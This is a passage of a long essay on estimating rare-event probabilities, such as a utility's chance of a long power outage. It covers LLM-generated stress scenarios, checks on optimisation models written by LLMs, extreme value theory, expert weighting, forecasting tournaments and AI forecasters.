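*LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) examines how language models choose the numbers in economic stress scenarios. The latest version uses runs from August 2026. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, wrote severe scenarios set in the G7 countries in late 2027. Each scenario included figures for growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate, a written explanation, and a list of exposed industries.

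Soleimani used 30 prompts, each describing a different kind of crisis, for all seven countries. Each prompt was tested with and without recent news, and with and without economic profiles of similar countries, which makes 840 scenarios per run. Soleimani did two runs with GPT and one with Llama. After automatic checks, 2,420 scenarios remained.

Each prompt described a contained, severe or systemic crisis and gave a suggested range for how far growth would fall below the International Monetary Fund's forecast. GPT's average shortfalls were 1.98, 3.99 and 6.32 percentage points. Each was within 0.2 points of the middle of its suggested range, although the prompts included an instruction not to default to the middle. A formula then turned each scenario into losses on an investment portfolio. The choice of prompt accounted for about 87% of the variation in losses from GPT's scenarios that the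 other factors did not explain, compared with 40% for Llama's.

Soleimani acknowledges that much of that 87% was built into the experiment, because the prompts suggested how severe the answers should be. In a further GPT run without the suggested ranges, the average shortfall dropped from 3.85 to 2.20 points and the scenarios varied less than half as much, yet GPT still labelled 95% of them "severe". The worst recessions therefore depended on the prompts, though this run cannot show which set of recessions is more realistic.

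The utility would have the same problem if it asked a model what a long outage would cost. Suppose the prompt suggests 200 to 600 million and the model estimates 400 million. If the plan prevents 90% of the damage, the break-even probability is 1.39%. If the prompt instead suggests 100 to 300 million and the model estimates 200 million, the break-even probability doubles to 2.78%. The range in the prompt may therefore determine whether the utility buys the plan.

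GPT generated fairly similar recessions for every country. The shortfall was larger for the United States than for Italy, 4.10 points against 3.51, mostly because these recessions were subtracted from different official forecasts. The ten scenarios with the largest losses all came from a single prompt, about a crisis spreading from emerging markets.

### Stories and numbers that disagree

In Soleimani's test, the severity of a model's written explanation was only weakly related to the growth figures beside it, so a reviewer who reads a frightening story may wrongly assume that the figures are equally severe. A separate language classifier rated the severity of each explanation. If more severe stories always came with proportionally lower growth, the correlation between severity and growth would be −1. It was about −0.11 in the two GPT runs and −0.06 for Llama. Without the suggested ranges,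 GPT's correlation was almost exactly zero.

The suggested ranges may make the link look weaker than it is, because growth varies little within each level of severity. After a correction for this, GPT's correlation for contained crises was −0.85 in one run and −0.65 in the other. For severe and systemic crises, which made up 73% of GPT's scenarios, the correlation remained weak and its sign varied. Any errors in the classifier's ratings would also make a real link look weaker, and nobody has compared those ratings with economists' ratings. The evidence is strong enough to justify a board insisting on checking the numbers separately from the story.

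The smaller model also got its arithmetic wrong. Soleimani asked both models for the level of each variable and its change from the baseline. GPT's answers always agreed. In 89.5% of Llama's accepted scenarios, the stated change in at least one variable differed by more than 0.5 percentage points from the change its own figures implied. For example, a model might predict growth of −2% against a baseline of 1.5% and call this a fall of 2 points, when it is 3.5. (Banks have also translated shocks inconsistently, as the ECB's reverse stress test found.)

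The main plausibility check rejected 11.4% of Llama's scenarios but only 0.2% of GPT's. It tested for extreme values and contradictions between variables, so passing it did not mean an economist would find the scenario realistic. Two simpler checks found more problems, one by recalculating the changes and the other by measuring whether the answers clustered within the suggested range.

Repeating a run changes individual scenarios but hardly affects the averages. Only 54% of the growth figures were identical in the two GPT runs, but the average loss, as a multiple of a historical baseline, differed by at most 0.007. A stable average can still be wrong because it depends on the assumed effect of growth on share prices. GPT's average loss was 3.5 to 4.6 times the baseline, depending on whether Soleimani assumed that share prices fall 2% or 5% for each point of lost growth. An attempt to estimate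 this effect from 43 quarters of US data failed, and the relationship it found had the wrong sign.

Soleimani recommends using language models to describe how a crisis would spread and which industries it would hit, while people set its severity. The same ten industries came up most often in both GPT runs, although nobody has tested whether these are the right ones. The utility could ask a model what might fail after the northern line fails, and get the damage figures from its engineers.

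### Probabilities that are useful without being accurate

A language model can also supply a whole distribution, which a program then uses to choose a policy. *LLM-SAA* (Baek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three business decisions with real data for comparison: which kinds of sushi to offer Japanese customers, what to charge for cocoa products in the Philippines, and how many pairs of trousers a fashion retailer should stock.

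Baek and colleagues judged each distribution by the decision it led to, using a competitive ratio. When the aim is to reduce costs, the ratio is the cost of the best decision divided by the cost of the chosen one, so the best decision scores 100%. They also varied the conditions of each problem, such as the cost of the product, and recorded the worst score, because a bad distribution can produce a good decision by luck.

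Suppose the true probability of a long outage is 1.5%, one model estimates 1.3%, and another estimates 3%. The first estimate is much closer, but it leads the utility to reject the plan and pay an average of 6 million a year instead of 5.6 million, a ratio of 93%. The second leads the utility to correctly buy the plan, but it would also justify paying up to 10.8 million a year for it. At that price, the utility would pay a total of 11.4 million when it could have paid 6 million, a ratio of 53%. The first estimate leads to the wrong choice only when the price is between 4.68 and 5.4 million, and its worst ratio is 88%, at 4.68 million.

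Similarly, in the sushi test, rankings generated completely at random were closer to customers' real rankings, measured by Wasserstein distance, than those from GPT-4o, but they led to worse choices of what to sell. The random rankings were probably closer because they are spread out, so most real customers have one fairly near them. They probably led to worse choices because they contain no information about which sushi is popular. A planner choosing between generated distributions should therefore test the decisions they lead to, as well as their distance from the data.

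Describing a particular customer to the model also helped, and Baek and colleagues suggest this was because the descriptions encouraged more varied answers. The model's ranking was barely closer on average to that customer's real ranking (a distance of 0.367) than to a randomly chosen person's (0.369), so the improvement didn't come from predicting that customer better.

In the sushi test, just 15 real customer rankings were better than most of the model-generated distributions. With the trousers, the models did about as well as a simple baseline on average but better in the worst case. These results support using a language model when there is little or no data. They provide much less evidence about rare disasters, because sushi and trousers are familiar products and the researchers could check the answers against hundreds of real observations.

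### Writing the optimisation problem

Even after the numbers are settled, a language model can still formulate the wrong optimisation problem. In *DAOpt*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 write optimisation problems with uncertain data, then tested the solutions on new data. Their DAOpt system gives a language model worked examples for RSOME, software that handles the mathematics of robust problems, and has another agent check the code. The table compares DAOpt with asking the model directly.

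| Model and method | Problems with a valid solution | New cases that meet every constraint | New cases worse than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, average values only | 11% | 27% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, DRO | 42% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, DRO with DAOpt | 31% | 80% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, average values only | 36% | 27% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DRO | 39% | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DRO with DAOpt | 31% | 71% | 10% |

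DAOpt's solutions were much more reliable, but it produced them for fewer than a third of the problems. The last two columns appear to count only valid solutions. If so, GPT-4o succeeded in about 25% of all cases with DAOpt, compared with 14% when asked directly for a DRO solution.

Without DAOpt, the models often picked one scenario that looked bad and planned for that, instead of deriving the true worst case. Suppose the utility needs 100 megawatts of mobile plant. Small units normally supply 10 megawatts each but might supply only 8, and large units normally supply 20 but might supply only 15. Engineers expect at most one type to underperform. If the utility hires x small and y large units, it needs both

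8x + 20y ≥ 100 and 10x + 15y ≥ 100.

These two inequalities are the robust counterpart, a finite list of constraints that covers every case in the uncertainty set. A model that includes only the case where large units underperform omits the first inequality. Its solution might then be ten small units, which would supply only 80 megawatts if small units underperformed instead.

*Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this step called AutoRO-Bench. On 64 problems with two to five decision variables, GPT-5.4 derived the right counterpart 91% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 88% and Qwen3.6-Plus 81%. The researchers then gave the models eight short notes that DeepSeek had generated from its own mistakes, and the scores rose to 97%, 97% and 89%.

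On problems with six or seven variables, DeepSeek scored 76% without the notes and 85% with them. With the notes, it solved 81% of 32 problems described in ordinary language, compared with 75% for the best rival method. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, but every problem specified how far each quantity could vary. Risk narratives seldom do this, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can interpret a vague warning.

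AutoRO-Bench counts an answer as correct if it gives the right optimal cost. But as Talebi points out, two models can have the same best solution without being equivalent. If large units are the cheaper choice, the best solution to both the faulty and the correct version of the utility's problem is to hire only large units. The error would matter only if small units later became cheaper.

### Errors that checks catch and errors they miss

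*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides mistakes into syntactic and semantic errors. A syntactic error means that the code fails to run or the solver finds that no solution meets all the constraints. A semantic error means that the code runs but solves the wrong problem. Semantic errors were more common in the paper's test on industrial problems. When asked to review its own work three times, a model fixed 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones.

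Some semantic errors show up when a model's inputs change. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, developed automatic tests based on how any correct model must respond to such changes. For example, more capacity should never make the best result worse, and a company with no demand to meet should have no costs of meeting it. The tests never flagged a correct model, but they caught only 56.1% of the main kinds of error. They cannot detect a faulty constraint that doesn't affect the answer in any tested case.

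Unit errors are only partly detectable. If a model enters every cost in thousands instead of millions, the best policy stays the same. If it enters only the outage damage that way, 400 million becomes 400,000 and the utility never buys. Varying that figure may not reveal the mistake, because costs still rise and fall in the right direction. Checking specific examples can help. *VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar et al., 2026) describes a timber-storage problem in which the code wrongly divided a capacity of 200,000 by 10,000, so it would forbid storing 21 units. A solver produced that case, and a language model could easily determine that the original description allowed it.

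Other checks compare different stages of the translation. *ORSMT* (2026) describes a method that converts the written mathematics and the code into a common exact form to see whether they match. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) uses one language model to describe the solution in words and another to look for nonsense, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it.

A wrong but consistent reading can pass all of these checks. For example, the board means "a long outage, at most once in 100 years" as a requirement, but a language model reads it as a forecast. The code runs, the units are right and the recommendation not to buy sounds sensible. One of Li and Hai's tests could catch the mistake by raising the limit from 1% to 2%. Relaxing a requirement should never increase costs, but under the wrong reading the worst-case cost rises from 4 million to 5.8 million. However, the test works only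 if it treats the 1% as a requirement, and a language model normally gets this from the same sentence. If it misreads the sentence again, the higher cost looks correct.

People make such mistakes too. Talebi's formula for a chance constraint requires the constraint to hold with probability at least α, but the accompanying text calls α the acceptable probability of violating it. If the utility entered the board's 1% as α, the solver would accept, without reporting an error, a policy that kept losses within the limit in only one year out of 100.

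### Keeping several translations

If no automatic check can settle what a sentence means, the utility can keep several readings and ask the person who wrote it which one they meant. *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* (Straitouri, Kim and Tambe, 2026) proposes a way to choose which readings to keep. A language model writes many candidate optimisation models, and the method estimates how likely the language model was to write each one. An evaluator, which can be the same language model, ranks the candidates. Starting from the best, the method keeps candidates until their combined probability reaches 1 − α, for an α the user chooses.

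Suppose the model interprets the board's sentence as a forecast with probability 50%, as a requirement with probability 30%, and in other ways with probability 20%. The evaluator ranks the forecast first and the requirement second. With α at 0.25, the method keeps both, since together they reach 80%, and the board can see that one interpretation leads to buying and the other does not. With α at 0.5, the method keeps only the forecast.

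Straitouri and colleagues prove two guarantees about a portfolio of k candidates. If the evaluator ranks candidates exactly as people would, the portfolio contains the k best. If instead the generator gives better candidates higher probabilities, and α is below 0.5, the portfolio contains more than a fraction (1 − 2α)/k of the k best, however poor the evaluator is. For example, with α at 0.25 and two candidates, the portfolio contains more than 25% of the best two, so it must include at least one of them. In general, the second guarantee ensures only that the portfolio includes one of the k best candidates, which may not be the very best.

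Neither guarantee applies in the utility's example, because both the generator and the evaluator are biased toward the wrong reading. The portfolio includes the right one only because α was small enough. If the model had written the forecast version 95% of the time, a portfolio with α at 0.25 would have contained only that version. Adding a second model or a simulated expert panel may not help if it makes the same mistake.

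The researchers tested the method on 25 problems, with GPT-5.4-nano writing 50 candidates for each. GPT-5.4, which had the correct solutions, scored the results. The worst candidate in a portfolio tended to score higher than the worst in a random selection of the same size. No people took part, so the experiment did not test whether a manager would recognise the right model among several plausible ones. The utility could make this easier by showing the board what each version assumes and recommends in plain words instead of equations.

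## Choosing probabilities for rare events

After the board settles what its sentence means, the utility still needs a probability p for a long outage, and the engineers can't get one just by translating the sentence into a constraint. The utility can estimate p from its own records, extrapolate from smaller storms, multiply the probabilities along a chain of causes, or ask forecasters.

### What a quiet record rules out

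Statisticians turn an event-free record into an upper limit by asking how large p could be before the record became surprising. The chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 years, this gives the 13.9% limit found earlier. For longer records, the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. The utility would need 215 years without an event to bring the limit below its break-even probability of 1.39%.

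The 13.9% limit means that if p were any higher, fewer than 5% of 20-year records would contain no events. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 13.9%, and it is not an estimate of p. A planner who used it as an estimate would pay up to 50 million a year for the backup plan.

A utility can reach 215 years by pooling records, since eleven similar utilities with 20 years each without a long outage have 220 between them. The formula treats every year at every utility as an independent trial, but one mild decade could have spared all eleven. If their outages always came together, the eleven records would contain no more information than one. The utility must also include neighbours that did have long outages, or the pool will show none only because of how the utility chose its members.

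A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution for p and updates it with the record. For yes-or-no events, a beta(a, b) prior is convenient and works as if the analyst had already seen a outages in a + b years. After n more years without an outage, the average value of p is a/(a + b + n). The utility needs only this average to minimise its expected loss this year.

| Prior | Works like earlier evidence of | Average p after 20 quiet years | Decision |
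|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (every p from 0 to 1 equally likely) | 1 outage in 2 years | 4.5% | Buy |
| Jeffreys, a common default | half an outage in 1 year | 2.4% | Buy |
| Records of other grids | 3 outages in 400 years | 0.71% | Do not buy |
| Engineering model, given the weight of 100 years | 0.2 outages in 100 years | 0.17% | Do not buy |

All four analysts saw the same 20 years, so the prior determined the decision. The uniform prior starts from an average probability of 50%, so it is less neutral than it may look, and it would favour buying until the record reached 70 quiet years. Its result also depends on how the analyst divides up the danger. If she gives separate uniform priors to outages from storms, floods and cyberattacks, the chance of at least one rises to about 13%. With such a short record, the utility's time is better spent justifying the prior, for example by finding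 out which other grids resemble its own.

### Extrapolating from smaller extremes

The record does contain smaller events. Extreme value theory uses the sizes of moderately large events to estimate the chance of much larger ones. Let X be the size of an event and u a high threshold. Among events above u, the chance of exceeding it by more than y is approximately

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

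Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ how quickly the tail thins out. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, in which enormous events remain possible, and a negative ξ gives a largest possible size of u − σ/ξ. Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s that excesses over a high enough threshold approach this form for nearly all common distributions. An analyst can therefore fit σ and ξ without knowing the whole distribution.

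Suppose that 40 storms in the utility's 20 years each brought down more than 10 power lines, and that a long outage begins when 40 lines fail. If σ is 6 lines, the result depends on ξ as follows.

| ξ | Chance that one of these storms reaches 40 lines | Approximate yearly chance of a long outage |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.67% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 6.3% |

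With 40 storms, the standard error of ξ is about 0.16. If the best estimate were zero, every row would fit the data reasonably well, and the utility still could not tell whether to buy. The theory still helps by showing that the answer depends on the shape of the tail. Longer records from similar grids could narrow the range of plausible shapes.

The method assumes that the threshold is high enough, that storms are independent, and that future storms will come from the same process as past ones. It fails badly when a new mechanism causes the extreme. Suppose that above a certain river level, water enters a switching station and disconnects 30 lines at once. No storm on record reached that level, so the 40 measurements don't reflect this danger. The curve could fit all of them perfectly and still badly underestimate the chance of losing 40 lines. Past storm damage is even less relevant to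 cyberattacks.

### Breaking the event into steps

An event that nobody has seen may consist of steps that people have seen. Decomposition multiplies their conditional probabilities. If a long outage requires both the northern and the southern line to fail, then

P(both fail) = P(northern fails) × P(southern fails | northern fails).

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) lists breaking a problem into parts among the promising ways to improve people's probability judgements. But when analysts multiply the parts, they often use the second event's overall probability instead of its probability given the first. In the storm network described earlier, severe storms come in 10% of years, and the northern line fails in 20% of those years and 1% of the rest, or 2.9% overall. If the southern line behaves the same way, treating the failures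 as independent puts the chance of both at 0.029 × 0.029, or 0.08% a year. The correct figure is 0.10 × 0.20² + 0.90 × 0.01², or 0.41%, which is about five times as high because a northern failure usually means that there is a storm.

Missing paths are harder to spot. A chain of steps gives the probability of one path to disaster, so the estimated total is too low if the analyst leaves out another. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe an example in *Probing the Improbable*. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They were leading physicists who knew the stakes and understood the underlying theory, but they left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. The yield was 15 megatons, and fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

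Small errors also multiply. An analyst who estimates the probability of each of five steps at half its true value gets a product 32 times too small, although no single estimate looks unreasonable.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues draw a general conclusion from such failures. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a decision-maker needs is

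P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The total chance is then about one in a million, or about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

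An error rate of one in a thousand is not high for scientific papers. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. Ord and colleagues divide possible faults into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of its theory, since nobody then knew about radioactive heat. The prediction of the Castle Bravo nuclear test's yield was wrong because the model left out lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

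Four objections test the argument:

- *A flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower.* It could, but almost any other probability is higher than one in a billion, so doubt pushes an extremely low estimate up. By the same reasoning, it pushes an extremely high one down.
- *Every argument might be flawed, so nothing can ever be shown to be safe.* A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in a million, and the total in the example falls to about two in a billion.
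- *The reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil.* Nobody knows of a mechanism by which dropping a pencil could end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.
- *The paper might be flawed too.* Suppose it has a 90% chance of being wrong and the report deserves to be taken at face value in that case. The probability is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

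The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of the event if the argument is unsound, because there is seldom any evidence for it. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it could produce "strange matter" that would consume the Earth, and calculated a probability below two in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being flawed. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived bombardment by cosmic rays, but anyone able to observe this must live on a planet that survived. Correcting the flaw lowered the limit to below one in a trillion, so a mistake in a safety argument is not in itself evidence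 of danger.

For the utility, the correction often makes little practical difference. Suppose a consultant puts p at 0.01%, but the report has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, in which case p would be 3%. The corrected figure is 0.04%, four times the consultant's but still far below break-even. The chance of a serious flaw would have to exceed 46% before the utility should buy. The correction matters most when the possible loss is enormous and the risk seems acceptable only because its estimated probability is tiny.

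### Weighting experts by their record

When experts disagree, the utility can average their estimates or give more weight to those who have shown better judgement. Roger Cooke's "classical model", set out in a 1991 book, weights experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, an expert gives low, middle and high values, which she expects the truth to fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time.

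A well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the answers below her low values, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her high values. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these proportions by chance at least as badly as the expert being scored. The method weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, so an expert can't get much weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. It then takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions, often leaving out experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

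Suppose the utility asks the two engineers who put p at 0.5% and 3% ten questions about repair times and storm damage. For the first engineer, one true answer falls below her range, eight fall inside it and one falls above, with the eight split evenly around her middle values. Her calibration score is 0.83. For the second engineer, three true answers fall below his range, four inside and three above, and his score is 0.002. Even if his ranges are narrow enough to double his weight, the first engineer gets over 99% of the total weight. The combined estimate is 0.51%, so the utility does not buy, whereas equal weights would have given 1.75% and led it to buy.

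*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* cites applications of structured elicitation that include volcanic eruptions and foodborne disease. Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 by holding out some of the test questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on a score combining calibration and precision, although equal weights were better on calibration alone. This is good evidence that the weights carry over to similar questions, but they may not carry over to unprecedented events, because an engineer who knows how long repairs take may know no more than others about floods in switching stations.

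### A tournament on catastrophic risks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly tested that question. In 2022, 169 people forecast outcomes ranging from the cost of hydrogen to human extinction. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters. That name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a series of US intelligence forecasting contests between 2011 and 2015. Mellers and colleagues explain that the project gave it to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each year, and that these forecasters stayed accurate in later years.

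Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the largest dangers. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The forecasters who were more accurate on short-term questions did not favour either side, so short-term accuracy gives no reason to trust one side over the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasters' accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. People's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation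 with their estimates of the long-term risks.

The lack of correlation leaves the dispute open. It does not show that skill is irrelevant to long-term risks, because there were only 38 questions and the tournament's regular participants were already similar in accuracy. The simple rules also did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and always predicting that such events won't happen scores well on those questions.

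Both groups had trouble forecasting rapid change, underestimating progress in AI and overestimating it in green technology. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. More questions will resolve in 2030, though most of the catastrophes have such low probabilities by then that their absence will be only weak evidence of the forecasts' accuracy.

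### Why scores barely separate small probabilities

Forecasting contests usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. (Mellers and colleagues' definition adds the squared errors for the event and for its absence, which doubles every score.) If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

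p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

If an event's true probability is p, a forecast of f has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is unavoidable, so a bad forecast raises the expected score by (f − p)². If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and someone forecasts 1 in 10,000, the increase is 0.0009², or 0.00000081. The unavoidable term is 0.000999, which is over 1,000 times as large.

A forecaster who gives too low a probability will usually score better than one who gives the correct probability, because on 38 independent questions of this kind there is a 96% chance that none of the events happens. It would take about 20,000 questions for the correct forecast's expected advantage to reach twice its standard error.

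The log score penalizes a forecast by −ln of the probability it gave to whatever happened. If the event occurs, the penalty is 9.2 for a forecast of 1 in 10,000 and 6.9 for one of 1 in 1,000. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the lower forecast's expected penalty is 0.0014 higher per question. This gap is far larger than under the Brier score, but the noise is larger too, and telling the two forecasters apart would still take about 11,000 questions. Changing the score doesn't make up for the lack of observed events. The log score also becomes infinite if someone forecasts zero and the event occurs.

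In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a loss designed for very small probabilities. With p and f as before, it is

∫ from p to f of (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the forecast is zero. The exponent α controls how much larger the penalty is for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor. At about 1.5 the two penalties are nearly equal, and above that the penalty for underestimates is larger. Parulekar and Liu also multiply each loss by p^(α−2), so that a tenfold error produces about the same loss whether the true probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The table gives the expected loss for three errors when the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Each row has its own units, so losses can be compared only within a row.

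| Score | Forecast 1 in 10,000 | Forecast 1 in 100 | Forecast 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.00000081 | 0.000081 | 0.000001 |
| Log | 0.0014 | 0.0067 | Infinite |
| New loss, α = 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 59 |
| New loss, α = 2 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 993 |

The Brier score penalizes a tenfold overestimate 100 times as much as a tenfold underestimate, and it barely distinguishes a forecast of 1 in 10,000 from one of zero. A planner worried about overlooked disasters would want underestimates penalized more heavily, which the new loss can do. But computing that loss requires knowing the true probability, p. Parulekar and Liu could compute it because they were studying language models, and earlier researchers had measured the true probabilities using over four billion random inputs. The utility cannot measure the probability of its next long outage through repeated trials, so it cannot use the new loss to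 score a forecast of that outage.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the latest round, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on a separate benchmark.

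Some of that benchmark's questions come with a prediction market's current price. An August 2026 analysis, *The copier line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A bot can do well there by staying close to the market, but there is no liquid market for the utility's long outage. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus questions are all short-term is fair.

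These results are weak evidence about forecasts of rare events. The arithmetic of scoring applies to bots too, so a system that put every 1-in-1,000 danger at 1 in 10,000 could still tie with the professionals. AI forecasters may also struggle with unprecedented events. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), their great advantage is that they can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis. An unprecedented event has no base rate of its own. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that nobody has yet shown that AI does as well on long-term questions, or on conditional ones such as how a policy would change a risk. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and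 it solved one by November.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that collects probabilities of catastrophes from several language models. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that the models estimated the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such probabilities do not come from any validated model or method, and that expressing fears as numbers gives those fears unearned authority.

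The dashboard also covers much smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, and this part can be checked. Harford notes that these losses are observable and might tell us something about larger risks. Ord and colleagues recommend the same test for any risk estimate. The utility could ask an AI forecaster for the chance of outages longer than six hours, one day and three days on 100 different grids, then compare the answers with what happens. Good results would support the forecaster's figure for ten-day outages, provided the longest outages have the same causes as the shorter ones, a condition that extreme value theory also requires.

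### Probabilities inside a model and in the world

Other researchers estimate rare probabilities in language models very precisely, but these are probabilities of what a model will write. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response to a given prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The chance that a model produces a toxic story, for example, is the sum of the probabilities of all the toxic stories it could write.

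Such numbers matter to the companies that run the models because an output can itself be harmful. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs on average once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. Plain sampling is as slow here as in the storm simulator, so researchers have turned to similar methods.

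Liu and colleagues use a method similar to multilevel splitting. They pause the model at several points while it writes, group the unfinished responses by how likely each seems to end in the failure, and continue more copies from the groups where failure seems more likely. Each copy has a weight, and the total weight of each group stays the same. They prove that the estimate is right on average however the groups are chosen, though poorly chosen groups make it noisier. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues instead sample from an exponentially tilted version of the model's distribution and correct for the tilt with importance weights. They used this method to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

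Parulekar and Liu estimated the chance that random text would make a small model choose a particular next token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their method was generally more accurate when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more. An auditor therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing a method.

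Even for an AI company, a probability computed inside the model is only part of the answer, because real users' prompts differ from the test prompts. Dorman and colleagues point to a 2025 method by Jones and others for extrapolating from a small set of prompts to a much larger one, which Parulekar and Liu describe as an application of extreme value theory. The extrapolation can fail if users discover a kind of prompt that the test set did not contain.

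For a power cut, the gap between a model's probability and the real one is much wider. Suppose the utility asks a language model 10,000 times to write next year's regional news, and 300 of the stories include a long outage. The frequency, 3% with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, is well above break-even. Better sampling could make that figure as precise as the utility likes, but the figure would still measure how often the model writes about outages. The news and fiction the model learned from contain far more disasters than ordinary life does. The 1.2% from the utility's grid simulator is also a model's probability, and it deserves more trust only because engineers can check the simulator's weather, equipment faults and repair times against real ones.

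## How imagined catastrophes come to be overweighted

The utility has to imagine long outages because its record contains none. But writing and discussing these scenarios can raise p, the yearly probability it assigns to a long outage, without adding any evidence. People tend to judge an event more likely after imagining it or reading its details. The way planners count, select and compare scenarios would also inflate p, even if everyone judged each scenario fairly.

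### Imagination and detail

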